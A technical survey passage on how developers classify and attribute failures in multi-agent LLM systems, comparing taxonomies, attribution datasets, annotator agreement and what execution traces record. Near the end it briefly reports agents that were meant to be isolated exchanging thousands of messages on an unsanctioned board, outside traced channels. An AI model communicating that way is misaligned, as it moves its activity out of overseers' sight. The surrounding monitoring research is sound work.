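Suppose an agent mistypes a command, corrects it, opens the wrong file and then draws three false conclusions from that file. The TRAIL method could mark five errors, three of them in reasoning. The rule in *Aegis* would count only one failure, opening the wrong file, and Zhu and colleagues would probably choose the same one. From the same runs, a developer using TRAIL's tally would work on reasoning, while a developer using either of the other methods would work on file retrieval. Identifying the mistake that led to the others is usually more useful for repair, but the complete list is also useful because a mistyped command that did no harm this time may do harm in another run.

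*DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026), a paper on failure attribution, distinguishes both approaches from searching for the decisive error, the one whose correction would have made the run succeed.

### What developers report

Bug reports show a different mix of failures than logs do. About half of the framework bugs that Zhang and colleagues studied came from general programming faults. MAST has no mode for such faults, because all 14 of its modes describe something an agent did or failed to do. TRAIL has types for technical problems, such as missing credentials, wrong tool definitions and services that return errors, but its annotators rarely used them.

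Much of this difference comes from how each group collected its material. Zhang and colleagues took the most recent closed bug reports with a linked repair, up to 500 per framework, and kept those whose repair changed the core of the framework. This excluded problems in applications, such as a badly worded prompt. They also dropped reports that described several bugs, since each report had to yield one cause. Cemri and colleagues ran finished systems on benchmark tasks. Before collecting traces, they would presumably have fixed or left out any system that crashed on installation.

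Neither distribution therefore estimates what share of a developer's own failures comes from code. A developer building on a new framework version should expect a larger share from code than one whose program has run for months without a crash.

Bug reports are better evidence than logs about the causes of defects. A reader of logs usually sees only the effect, but when a maintainer has merged a repair, researchers can examine the edit and record the cause separately from the symptom. *A Comprehensive Study of Implementation Bugs in Multi-modal Agents* (2026) covers 158 bugs in agents that also handle images and other media. It records how each bug appeared to the user and within the affected component, and which of seven root causes produced it. *When Agents Fail* (2026) likewise separates the type of bug, its cause, its effect and the component concerned, in reports from Stack Overflow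 and GitHub.

Some bugs involve both the model and the code around it. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) searched the reports of four projects (Codex, Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI) for bugs that appear only when the model gives a particular kind of response. For example, a program might handle one tool call per message correctly but lose the second when a model sends two. In the log, the agent would seem to have done only half its work, and an annotator using MAST's list would label the agent's behaviour, even though the fix belongs in the code that reads the message.

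### One label, three repairs

Cemri and colleagues describe a run in which a user asked ChatDev for a two-player chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Ke8" or "Qd4". ChatDev instead produced a game that takes pairs of board coordinates. This is a clear case of disobeying the task specification, and any two annotators should agree on the label.

They would have much more trouble agreeing on what to change. Cemri and colleagues trace this mode to the way a system arranges its roles and workflow, unclear instructions from the user, and the limits of the model. Any of these could have caused the failure in the chess game.

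- The request may have been vague. If the user had written only "the usual way of entering moves", coordinates would be a defensible reading. The developer could have an agent restate the requirements and ask about unclear ones before anyone writes code.
- A message may have been missing. An agent that plans the product might summarise the request as "a two-player chess game with text input", and the programmer would then never see the notation. Here the developer should pass on the original request along with the summary.
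- The model may have been too weak. The programmer had the full request in front of it, with the examples, and wrote code for coordinates anyway, perhaps because that is easier. The options are then a better model or a test that enters "Qd4" and checks that the queen moves.

All three runs would end with the same wrong game and get the same label. If a developer counted 50 such failures and rewrote the prompts, the new prompts could fix only the failures that the old ones caused.

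Some of the later schemes separate these cases better. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has one type for essential information missing from the model's input and another for instructions the model did not follow. *AgentRx* (2026) gives its LLM judge a checklist to complete before choosing a label. For failures to follow a plan or instruction, one question is whether all the required information was already available at that step. A "no" suggests a missing message, which a "yes" would rule out. The judge needs to see the agent's input to answer this question, but many logs don't include it.

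The checklist is less helpful for distinguishing a vague request from a weak model, because how vague a request is depends partly on the model reading it. A strong model may infer the notation from a hint that a weaker one misses. In that case, either swapping in the stronger model or rewriting the request would stop the failure, so either could count as the right repair.

Broader categories are more likely to group failures that need different fixes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, grouped over sixty named error types into six clusters. It merged invented function names with wrong numbers of function calls because both are failures to identify the right tool. This grouping is sensible for a survey, but a developer would more likely fix the first by rejecting unknown names in code and the second by changing the instructions.

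Knowing the type of a failure narrows down its possible causes. If most failures are premature stops, someone debugging the system can first check the stopping condition and the agent that declares the work finished, and leave the search tool for later. Several causes still remain possible, and reading more logs with the same 14 labels will not narrow them down further.

### Other systems and newer models

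The failure frequencies in MAST depend heavily on which systems were sampled. With the same model and programming tasks, MetaGPT had fewer than half as many system design and inter-agent misalignment failures as ChatDev, but about one and a half times as many verification failures. AppWorld tended to stop too early, while HyperAgent's main failures were repeating steps and checking results incorrectly.

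TRAIL has a similar problem, which is partly deliberate. Its researchers added constraints to the coding agent's prompt, such as limits on output length, to provoke more errors, so some of the instruction-following errors exist because of those constraints.

Which failures can occur also depends on the architecture. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep their own private context. It argues that three MAST failure modes (lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps) do not arise there because they require a shared process. These modes make up 20.7 percent of MAST's labels. The argument is convincing for restarted conversations but doubtful for repeated steps, since a single agent with its own context can easily repeat a step.

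Runs can also fail because the benchmark task is defective, such as when a test rejects a correct solution. *Verifying the Verifiers* separates these defects from agents' errors. Human annotators made this distinction with a kappa of 0.929 on a software engineering benchmark, so it is workable. MAST's modes all describe failures inside the system, so a run that failed because of a defective task could only get a misleading label or none.

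A more detailed taxonomy needs more traces. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, random samples of 50 failed runs were enough to recover all 6 broad categories and all 11 subcategories, but only 81 percent of the 26 detailed labels. Samples of 200 runs recovered 92 percent of the detailed labels, and samples of 2,000 recovered 99 percent. By that standard, MAST's 150 traces should have been plenty for its three groups, but a few rare modes may be missing. The number of traces needed is probably higher than these figures suggest, because finding a type for the first time is harder than recovering one already on the list.

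A more serious limitation is that the models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, have all been superseded. With a model that follows instructions better, other failure modes should make up a larger share. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models fail in characteristically different ways, so the old percentages can't be assumed to hold for a new model. It also found that model judges given the same answers disagreed about the detailed causes, so some apparent differences between studies may come from the judges.

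No one seems to have fully repeated MAST's count on 2026 models. The closest study is *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied MAST's failure modes to runs by newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B had higher rates of nearly every mode in its failed runs, while Gemini 3 Flash had lower rates even when it failed.

Its most useful result is that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps, the most common failure mode in MAST, in 71 percent of its successful runs and 59 percent of its failed ones. The paper suggests that some repetition may just be how an agent explores a problem. A developer who suppressed repetition because it topped a list of failure types could easily make this agent worse. Studies that read only failed runs cannot reveal this risk, because they don't count how often the same modes occur in successful runs.

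## How people locate the decisive error in a failed run

A failure type such as "stopping too early" doesn't always show which step caused the failure. Failure attribution is the task of identifying that step and the agent that took it. Researchers score automated attribution methods against labels people made by reading logs, so it matters what rule those people followed and how often they agreed.

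### The Who&When definition

Most later work starts from a rule that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, which also introduced the Who&When dataset. They treat a run as a sequence of states and actions, τ = (*s*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>T</sub>), in which exactly one agent acts at each step. A mistake is a pair (*i*, *t*), meaning that agent *i* acted at step *t* and its action *a*<sub>t</sub> was wrong. The outcome *Z*(τ) is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded.

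To find out whether a mistake was decisive, imagine replacing *a*<sub>t</sub> with a correct action. Everything before step *t* stays the same, and the actions after it are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". This gives a modified run, τ<sup>(*i*,*t*)</sup>. The set of decisive errors is then

*C*(τ) = {(*i*, *t*) : *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ<sup>(*i*,*t*)</sup>) = 0}

A mistake is decisive if the original run failed but succeeds once that mistake is corrected. A run can contain several such mistakes, and the label goes to the one with the smallest *t*.

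Who&When contains 184 labelled failures from 127 systems. The systems are less varied than 127 separate designs would be, because one program, CaptainAgent, assembled 126 of them, one team for each task. Their logs are at most ten steps long. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, and the longest has 130 steps. The tasks come from GAIA and from AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming questions that need web research.

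Three experts on AI agents each labelled a third of the logs and marked any label they doubted. They then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, and finally each checked another's work. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per log in total. They used some of that time to retrace an agent's web searches and see whether a site lacked the information or the agent had overlooked it. Even so, the experts marked 15 to 30 percent of their labels as uncertain.

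The experts' written instructions also differ from the formula. The experts had to pick the agent that made the most serious mistake, with "some subjectivity" allowed, and then that agent's first mistake. Suppose a researcher makes a decisive error at step 2, while a programmer makes a harmless slip at step 3 and a much worse mistake at step 6. The formula selects the researcher's error at step 2. Under the instructions, the experts would choose the programmer and then the harmless slip at step 3. The experts also had to choose an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake, so every failed run in the dataset is blamed on an agent.

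### Two wrong figures

The label can depend on the phrase about adjusting later actions. Suppose a team of agents must find how many more people live in one city than in another. The true populations are 500,000 and 300,000, so the answer is 200,000. At step 2, a search agent copies the first figure as 550,000. At step 4, it copies the second as 320,000. A calculator agent subtracts them at step 5 and reports 230,000. The two mistakes are independent, and either alone would have made the answer wrong.

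| After the correction | Correct only step 2 | Correct only step 4 | Decisive error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every later step is ideal | 200,000, success | 250,000, failure, unless a later step rechecks the first figure | Step 2 |
| Later steps keep their own mistakes | 180,000, failure | 250,000, failure | None |
| The agents run again from that point | Success if the agent now copies the second figure correctly | Failure, unless an agent rechecks the first figure | Depends on the rerun |

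The wording in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* fits the top row best, since correctness is hardly ensured in a run that still has a mistake at step 4. But idealising the later steps makes the test too easy to pass. Suppose the search agent had also mistyped a web address at step 1 and fixed it immediately. If someone corrects the typing error and makes steps 2 to 5 ideal, the team answers 200,000, so the typing error counts as decisive. Because it is also the earliest such error, it gets the label. On this reading, the definition comes close to selecting whichever mistake came first, although it was meant to separate harmful mistakes from harmless ones.

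If later steps keep their mistakes, harmless slips no longer count as decisive, but a run like this one has no decisive error. An annotator who has to name one would probably choose step 2 because it came first. A developer who then fixed only the cause of that mistake would get 180,000 instead of 230,000.

Rerunning the agents after a correction shows what follows, so nobody has to imagine it. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for repairing failed runs, does this for programming tasks, where it can execute the edited run, and predicts the outcome for other tasks. Reruns can end differently, so a correction may fix only some of them. If the search agent miscopies the second figure half the time, half of the reruns succeed after step 2 is corrected, and someone has to decide whether that is enough to call the mistake at step 2 decisive. The Who&When annotators worked from the logs, so they had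 to imagine what would have followed a correction, and two careful readers could easily have imagined different outcomes.

### The last chance to recover

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule. They label the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, meaning that once that step is taken, every feasible continuation of the run ends in failure. Their dataset, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs code, but its planning and tool-use modules count as separate agents for labelling.

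A five-step run shows how the two rules come apart:

1. A planner asks for a short report on a company's sales.
2. A researcher invents a sales figure.
3. A writer puts the figure into the report.
4. A verifier, whose job is to check figures against their sources, approves the report.
5. The planner sends it to the user.

Under the Who&When rule, the decisive error is the researcher's at step 2, because with a true figure the rest of the run would have succeeded. Correcting the verifier's error at step 4 would also have saved the run, since the report would have been rejected and sent back for repair, but that error came later. Under the TraceElephant rule, the verifier is responsible for the failure, because until step 4 the system still had a check that should have caught the figure. Chen and colleagues use nearly the same case to explain their rule.

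The formula for inevitable failure does not give step 4 on its own. Language models respond somewhat randomly, so the planner always has a remote chance of spotting the invented figure at step 5. If that chance counts as a feasible recovery, failure becomes inevitable only when the report goes out. If the verifier never catches invented figures, failure was already inevitable at step 2. Chen and colleagues reach step 4 by adding, in words, that a mistake remains recoverable as long as a later agent is explicitly responsible for catching it.

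This makes the label depend on what each agent was told to do. If the verifier's prompt had asked it to check only the spelling, the failure would count as the researcher's, even if every message in the run were the same. That seems right, but it means people need to see the prompts to apply the rule properly.

Neither rule shows which agent performs worse. Suppose the researcher invents a figure in 40 of 100 runs and the verifier catches 36 of them, so four runs fail. The TraceElephant rule assigns all four failures to the verifier, although it caught 90 percent of the invented figures, and the Who&When rule assigns all four to the researcher. A developer who relied on the TraceElephant labels might spend a long time improving the verifier, even though it is the better of the two agents. The 36 runs in which the verifier caught the error would show how well it performs, but a dataset of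 failed runs leaves them out.

### How often readers agree

Both datasets ended up with labels that all the annotators accepted. Agreement after a discussion is weak evidence, though, because one annotator may simply have argued better. Agreement beforehand is more informative, and Chen and colleagues report it as Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

Here *D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement between annotators and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. As with Cohen's kappa, perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0, but alpha also works with more than two annotators and with incomplete sets of labels. Alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. By a common convention, labels are reliable at 0.8 or above, and about 0.67 is the minimum for tentative conclusions. The agent labels meet that minimum, and the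 step labels fall just below it.

Two people choosing steps at random from a long run would almost never pick the same one. If chance would make two annotators' labels differ 95 percent of the time, and any difference counts as a full disagreement, an alpha of 0.64 means the annotators named different steps in about 34 percent of comparisons. An automated method that matched one annotator's labels perfectly would have a step accuracy of about 66 percent when scored against another annotator's labels.

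It is unclear how many runs these figures cover. Chen and colleagues say they divided the runs evenly among three annotators for the first round, but calculating alpha requires at least two people to label the same run. Who&When divided its logs in a similar way, so most had only one independent label. Its published disagreement rates are for cases that an annotator had already marked as uncertain.

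An outside check of Who&When found more doubt about its labels than the annotators had reported. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 29 of the Magentic-One logs and judged the labels uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine of these, the agents had abandoned one plan and tried another, so a single log contained several attempts with separate mistakes. In five, the orchestrator and another agent shared the fault. In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step.

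In one log, Magentic-One tried four times to find information on a website, first by scrolling and then through a calendar. During the second attempt, the orchestrator told the web agent to click a control that did not exist, and the web agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Who&When places the decisive error in the first attempt, where the web agent failed to scroll to the bottom of a page as instructed. That was probably a mistake too, but it is hard to see why it should count as more decisive than the confusion over the calendar.

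Two different labels can be equally reasonable, so 14 out of 29 is not an error rate. Ma and colleagues were also arguing for a method that doesn't use such labels. Still, a difference of opinion doesn't easily explain the seven steps with no visible error.

Some of the uncertainty arises because the Who&When logs record what each agent produced but not everything it was given to read. When an agent reports a wrong figure, the reader often can't tell whether it misread a correct figure or passed on a wrong one. Chen and colleagues reviewed all 184 cases and concluded that in at least 21 percent, or about 39 logs, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from outputs alone. Adding the missing inputs should settle many of those cases. It would not help with the log of four attempts, which is difficult because the run went wrong several times.

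Single-step labels remain in use despite these problems, and models now produce many of them. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) assigned the earliest decisive error in each of 2,225 failures to one of eight categories, using a model judge when the logged evidence was inconclusive. A second judge did not reproduce the 305 judge labels on one mathematics benchmark, so the study dropped that benchmark from its analyses of causes.

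### Several valid answers

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, ICML 2026) introduces MP-Bench, a dataset that drops the assumption that each failure has one correct answer to which step was the decisive error. The paper argues that readers disagree because they have different ideas of how the task should have gone. For example, one reader may see writing code first as a mistake because they expected the team to search the web beforehand, while another sees nothing wrong with it.

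MP-Bench has 289 logs, 169 from Magentic-One and 120 from teams that CaptainAgent generated. Three annotators, whose experience in AI ranged from five to more than ten years, each read every log, which took about 346 hours in total. They marked every step they considered wrong, explained why, and described what the agent should have done instead. They did not have to reconcile their answers. Each step's consensus rate is the share of annotators who marked it, and MP-Bench ranks the steps by that rate.

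Of the steps that anyone marked, all three annotators marked 16.2 percent, exactly two marked 27.8 percent, and only one marked 56.1 percent. Kim and colleagues interpret this as evidence that attribution depends on perspective. Some of it surely does, but people also overlook things in long logs. Suppose the annotators agree on what counts as wrong, and there are eight subtle mistakes for every obvious one. If each annotator notices an obvious mistake 90 percent of the time and a subtle one 30 percent of the time, all three would mark 15 percent of the steps, two would mark 28 percent, and one would mark 57 percent. Oversight alone could therefore produce almost exactly the observed pattern. The real mix of oversight and differing perspectives is unknown, but the annotators' written reasons might help determine it.

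The annotators also had a different task from the one in Who&When. They were told to judge whether each action was correct and to mark a repeated mistake every time it occurred, but they were not asked whether correcting it would have saved the run. People can disagree about many minor mistakes and still agree on the decisive one, so the 56.1 percent doesn't measure how often they would have chosen different decisive errors.

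Since there is no single right answer, MP-Bench scores a method by how well its ranking of steps matches the annotators' ranking. The measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which search engines also use. It starts from the sum

DCG = Σ *g*<sub>r</sub> / log<sub>2</sub>(*r* + 1)

where *r* is a position in the method's ranking and *g*<sub>r</sub> is the value of the step placed there. Steps that more annotators marked are worth more, and a step loses value the further down the method puts it. Dividing by the sum for a perfect ranking gives a score between 0 and 1.

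Suppose all three annotators marked step 1, two marked step 3, one marked step 2, and one marked step 4. A method ranks the steps in the order 3, 1, 2, 4. If each step is worth one point per annotator who marked it, the method scores 0.93. If steps marked by three, two and one annotators are worth 7, 3 and 1 points, which puts more weight on consensus, it scores 0.85. A test that accepted only step 1 as the top answer would give it zero.

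To get a ranking from a language model, In, Kim and colleagues gave it the whole log three times and counted how often it named each step. The order of the six models then depended on the scoring. On the Magentic-One logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first under both of these versions, but o3-mini and GPT-5.1 traded places:

| Score on Magentic-One logs | Top five steps, extra weight on consensus | Whole ranking, less weight on consensus |
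|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 (1st) | 0.57 (1st) |
| o3-mini | 0.44 (2nd) | 0.44 (5th) |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 (5th) | 0.55 (2nd) |
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.22 |

GPT-5.1 was apparently better at finding steps that only some annotators had marked, and o3-mini at ranking the steps they agreed on near the top. The better choice depends on whether a developer wants one place to start or a full list of possible errors. One label per run is not enough to measure this difference.

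On the Magentic-One logs, all six models did better than a random ranking on every version of the score. On the CaptainAgent logs, five did, while o3-mini fell slightly below random on two of the four versions. Earlier tests on Who&When had found models close to chance at naming the step with the decisive error. Kim and colleagues conclude that those poor results came from the benchmark's design, not the models' lack of ability. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it used newer models, combined three answers from each, and gave credit for partial matches all at once. Scoring the same answers against both a single label and the consensus ranking would show how much of the improvement came from the measure. The experiment also presented the log in only one way, so it doesn't show whether reading step by step would rank differently under the new measure.

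The consensus ranking is probably more useful to a developer because it shows how many readers marked each step. A step that three independent readers marked is a safer place to start than one that a single reader chose. The top-ranked step still may not have caused the failure, since all three readers can notice a mistake that didn't affect the outcome.

### From a step to a part to edit

With a good step label, a developer can start at the labelled step of a 130-step log instead of searching the whole log, read what information the agent had, and ask why it acted as it did. Under the Who&When definition, the label also means that a correct action at that step would have made the run succeed, which the developer can check with a rerun.

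The Who&When definition of a decisive error replaces one action and holds the rest of the system fixed, including the prompts, the tools and the function that determines whose turn it is. It can therefore identify only an agent and a step, so it can't identify a bad speaking-order rule like the one in ShortsMaker, which is part of what stays fixed.

One of the Who&When tasks asks for a NASA award number, which appears in a paper linked at the bottom of a web article. The label for this run marks step 4 as the decisive error, but Ma and colleagues found no obvious error there. The run ended at step 24 because a content filter blocked a call to the model. When Ma and colleagues ran the task again and told the web agent to go straight to the bottom of the article, it moved down only one page because it had no tool for jumping to the end. They added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF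 files, and could then solve the task by changing the orchestrator's instructions. A developer might also want the program to recover from a blocked call. Someone who started from the label and rewrote the prompt of the agent at step 4 would have made none of these changes.

At least six of the logs that Ma and colleagues annotated end with a blocked call of this kind. When Chen and colleagues corrected individual steps and let the system continue, they found that many failures came from the system's design and that a correction often could not guarantee success. They therefore checked only whether the next three steps improved. If correcting a step improves the next few but doesn't save the run, the step fails the test for a decisive error, but the result is still useful evidence about the agent that took the step.

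MP-Bench collects descriptions of what an agent should have done, and these are more helpful for finding the part to edit. If the annotator writes that the web agent should have gone to the bottom of the page, the developer can check whether it had a tool for doing that. If it didn't, the tool set needs changing. If it had the right tool and didn't use it, the developer can next read the instruction it received, which another agent may have written several steps earlier.

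## What an execution trace must record

A developer can check what instruction an agent received only if the program saved it, and the Who&When logs omit these instructions. For diagnosis, a trace also needs the tool calls and the settings used during the run.

### How tracing works

Tracing code sits between an agent and whatever the agent calls. When the agent sends a request to a language model, the tracing code copies the request, passes it on, copies the reply and returns it to the agent. It can handle tool calls the same way. The trace records each call as a span with its own identifier, its start and end times, and the identifier of the call that caused it. In the basketball example, the web search agent's turn would be one span, and each of its three searches would be a smaller span that includes the turn's identifier. A developer who finds a bad search can follow these identifiers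 back to the agent that made it and the task it was working on.

The tracing code can be part of the agent framework, wrap each tool, or run as a proxy in front of the model. Chen and colleagues collected the TraceElephant runs through a proxy. They set each system to send its requests to the proxy instead of to the model provider, which left the agents' code unchanged. The proxy saved each request's messages and sampling settings, along with the response. Simple pattern matching then extracted the agents' names from markers such as "Planner:" and separated plain replies from tool calls.

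A proxy in front of the model misses anything that happens without a model call. CaptainAgent has a terminal component that runs code from the previous message directly, and an orchestrator that follows a simple rule can choose the next speaker without a model. The proxy captures evidence of these actions only if their results appear in a later request. It also records tool results only in the form the model receives. If the program cuts a 50-page document to two pages before the model reads it, the proxy records two pages. Tracing inside the tool would record all 50, and comparing the two records would reveal the cut.

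### A sample record

Chen and colleagues give a sample trace in which a team plans a three-day visit to Walt Disney World. This is its third step, with the configuration of the whole run in the last row:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Step | 3 |
| Agent | SearchAgent |
| Input context | Find ticket options for a three-day Disney World visit. |
| Output | Searching ticket types and pricing. |
| Tool | web_search |
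| Tool arguments | Disney World three-day ticket options |
| Tool result | Standard tickets allow one park per day; park-hopper tickets allow multiple parks per day. |
| Tool status | Success |
| Configuration | Four agents and their prompts, one tool, and the program's code |

If the final plan recommends the wrong ticket, the tool result shows whether the search returned false information, the tool call's arguments show whether the agent searched for the wrong thing, and the input context shows whether another agent misled it. The output alone, "Searching ticket types and pricing", would not distinguish between these causes.

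A real trace should have the full text of each request, but the input contexts in this sample are one-line summaries. At step 5, a verifier has to check whether the plan is feasible "for a family", although the user asked about a first-time visitor and mentioned no family. The summary doesn't show where the reference to a family came from or whether the verifier received the plan.

### What happened when researchers removed fields

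TraceElephant provides the most direct evidence on how much these fields help. Chen and colleagues collected 380 runs, of which 220 failed: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent. The first two systems worked on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, and SWE-Agent worked on software repairs from the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark. The researchers ran each task several times, so some failures come from the same task.

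GPT-4o then had to name the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failed run. In the all-at-once method, the model read the whole trace in one go. In the agentic method, it could look through the outputs of all the steps and open the full input and output of any step. In both cases it had the correct answer to the task or, for software repairs, the test results.

The researchers repeated this with parts of the trace missing. "Metadata" here means information about the whole run, including the task instruction, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

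| Information available | All-at-once: agent accuracy | All-at-once: step accuracy | Agentic: agent accuracy | Agentic: step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The paper's headline result is that full traces improve accuracy by up to 76 percent. This is a relative gain, from 0.17 to 0.30. The absolute gain is 13 percentage points, or roughly 29 more correct answers in 220 runs. The published version gives the relative gain as 76.5 percent, which is more precise than the rounded accuracies allow, since they fit any gain from about 73 to 84 percent.

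Complete information improves accuracy by almost the same amount for finding the step (13 percentage points) as for finding the agent (12 points). Chen and colleagues conclude that finding the step depends more on complete information because its relative gain is 76 percent, compared with 22 percent for the agent. But the relative gain for the step is larger mainly because step accuracy was so low to begin with.

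Under the agentic method, removing the inputs lowered step accuracy by 11 points, removing the metadata lowered it by 7, and removing both lowered it by 13. The combined loss is smaller than the 18-point sum, probably because the two kinds of information overlap, as an agent's input usually includes the task and its own prompt. A 13-point difference is too large to be explained by sampling error in 220 runs, but the 4-point difference between removing the inputs and removing the metadata could be chance.

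Part of the gain may come from how the annotators chose their labels. Their rule depends on what the prompts told each agent to check, and a method without the prompts lacks that information. The experiment therefore shows that inputs and metadata help a model match these labels, but not necessarily that they help a developer repair the system. Still, the output-only scores for the all-at-once method are close to GPT-4o's on Who&When, which used a different labelling rule.

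Even with full traces, GPT-4o named the wrong step in about 70 percent of runs. In Magentic-One, step accuracy was 52 percent when the labelled step was in the last third of the run, but 8 percent when it was in the first third. A bad plan may not produce a visible error until much later, and recording the plan's input doesn't change that. A newer model might make better use of the extra fields, but it might also guess better without them, so the gain from recording them could be larger or smaller.

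### Agents that work at the same time

Both TraceElephant and Who&When assume that exactly one agent acts at each step. Under that assumption, a log can list the steps in order without losing information. But in ShortsMaker, the voice actor and the graphic designer both need only the script, so a developer could let them work at the same time. A turn-by-turn log has to list one before the other, and a reader may wrongly assume that the second agent knew what the first had done.

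The order of log entries can also make an agent seem at fault when it isn't. Suppose a writer starts a report at 10:00:00 with a budget of $5,000 in its input and finishes at 10:00:40. At 10:00:20, a planner posts a corrected budget of $4,000. A log sorted by finishing time lists the correction before the report with the old figure, as though the writer had ignored the planner. But the writer never received the correction, so the fix is to make the writer wait for the correction or to send the writer the new figure. Start times would help in this case, but clocks on different machines can differ by more than the time between two messages.

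A better solution is to record which messages each step had in its input. Write *a* → *b* if step *b* received a message from step *a*. Step *a* then comes before step *b* whenever a chain of arrows leads from *a* to *b*. If no chain leads in either direction, neither step could have influenced the other through the recorded messages, and their order in the log means nothing. This arrangement is a partial order, because it ranks some pairs of steps and leaves others unranked. For one ShortsMaker video it would be:

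script → voice → video

script → images → video

If the voice in the video reads the wrong text, a developer can trace the error back through the voice actor to the script without checking the designer. The Who&When rule picks the earliest decisive error, but a partial order may not have one. If the voice actor and the designer make errors in parallel, neither error comes first.

The identifier of the calling step isn't enough to build this order. The director's step depends on two messages, but a single "caused by" field can hold only one. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) represents each run as a tree, in which every step has one parent, so it has to unroll runs that don't fit. Unrolling usually means copying a shared step under each of its parents.

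Some methods record these dependencies during the run, while others reconstruct them afterwards. *CausalFlow* logs them as the agent works, linking each tool response to its call and each reasoning step to the previous one and to the observations it refers to. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) links steps by matching data such as variable names, and stores the exact output and input with each link. *AgentTrace* (2026) combines links for sequence, communication and shared data, and reports accurate results on 550 failure scenarios without using a language model for diagnosis. These scenarios are synthetic, so their dependencies may be cleaner than those in a real program.

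In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) had an agent turn each failed trace into a graph before looking for the error. This improved attribution with several models and gave the best results yet on Who&When. Because the Who&When logs lack the agents' inputs, at least some of the dependencies in the graph must be inferred from the text, and these inferences are least reliable where the log is ambiguous. A trace that records the dependencies makes it unnecessary to infer them.

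Dependencies narrow the search for a defect only if agents read different inputs. AutoGen's selector team sends every message to every agent, so each step depends on all the earlier ones, and the partial order is the same as the log order. A trace that covers only the official channel can also miss interactions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board.

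### OpenTelemetry's shared format

A diagnostic tool written for one framework can't read another's traces if the two name their fields differently. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software, is developing conventions for generative AI. Ordinary tracing had spans for web requests and database queries, but Greptime (2026), a database company, notes that there were none for invoking an agent. The new conventions add operations such as `invoke_agent`, `execute_tool` and `chat`.

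OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* assigns each field a level that tells developers of tracing software whether to include it. In April 2026, the main fields for model and tool calls were at these levels (a token is a word or part of a word):

| Level | Fields |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation; for model calls, the provider |
| Required under some conditions | Requested model, conversation identifier, type of error |
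| Recommended | Model that responded, temperature, reason for stopping, token counts, tool name and description |
| Opt-in | Messages sent to the model, its output, system instructions, tool definitions, tool arguments and results |

A default trace has neither the inputs nor the outputs, because developers must opt in to recording them. It therefore contains less of the conversation than the output-only logs in TraceElephant's experiment, on which GPT-4o found the labelled step only about one time in six.

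Some defects are still easy to find in a default trace. The ShortsMaker loop would appear as the same few agent names repeating after the video is finished, which is noticeable without reading any messages. A model reply that hit its token limit has "length" as its stop reason. A slow tool shows up in the timings, and a crash shows up in the error field.

The Milan report would look completely normal in the trace, which would show that an agent called its search tool successfully and how many tokens it used, but not which city it searched for. The SmolAgents defect, where a prompt listed an argument as "request" instead of "task", is also hard to identify without the opt-in fields. A developer would need the prompt to find the wrong name and the tool definition to find the right one. OpenTelemetry advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large.

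Recording an agent's version can make up for some of this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has a field for the version, to be filled in when available. If the developer keeps old versions of the program, someone reading the trace can use this field to look up the prompts, tool definitions and speaking-order rule that were in use. They can't use it to recover anything the program assembled during the run, such as a summary of the conversation so far.

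The conventions are unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and the old page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now only links to the new location. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a guide from the software vendor TrueFoundry, that the conventions were still under development on 21 August and had no official release. Field names may therefore change, and Groves (2026), a Datadog engineer, warns in the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* that mismatched names fail silently. One layer of software that doesn't follow the conventions can also break the trace of a whole run. For example, if a framework fails to pass on the parent's identifier, its tool calls will appear to belong to another run.

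### Storage and privacy

Recording every input takes up much more space than recording outputs, because each request to a model often repeats the conversation so far. Suppose a run has *n* model calls, each of which adds a message of *m* tokens and reads all the earlier messages. The outputs take up *nm* tokens, while the inputs take up

*m* × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

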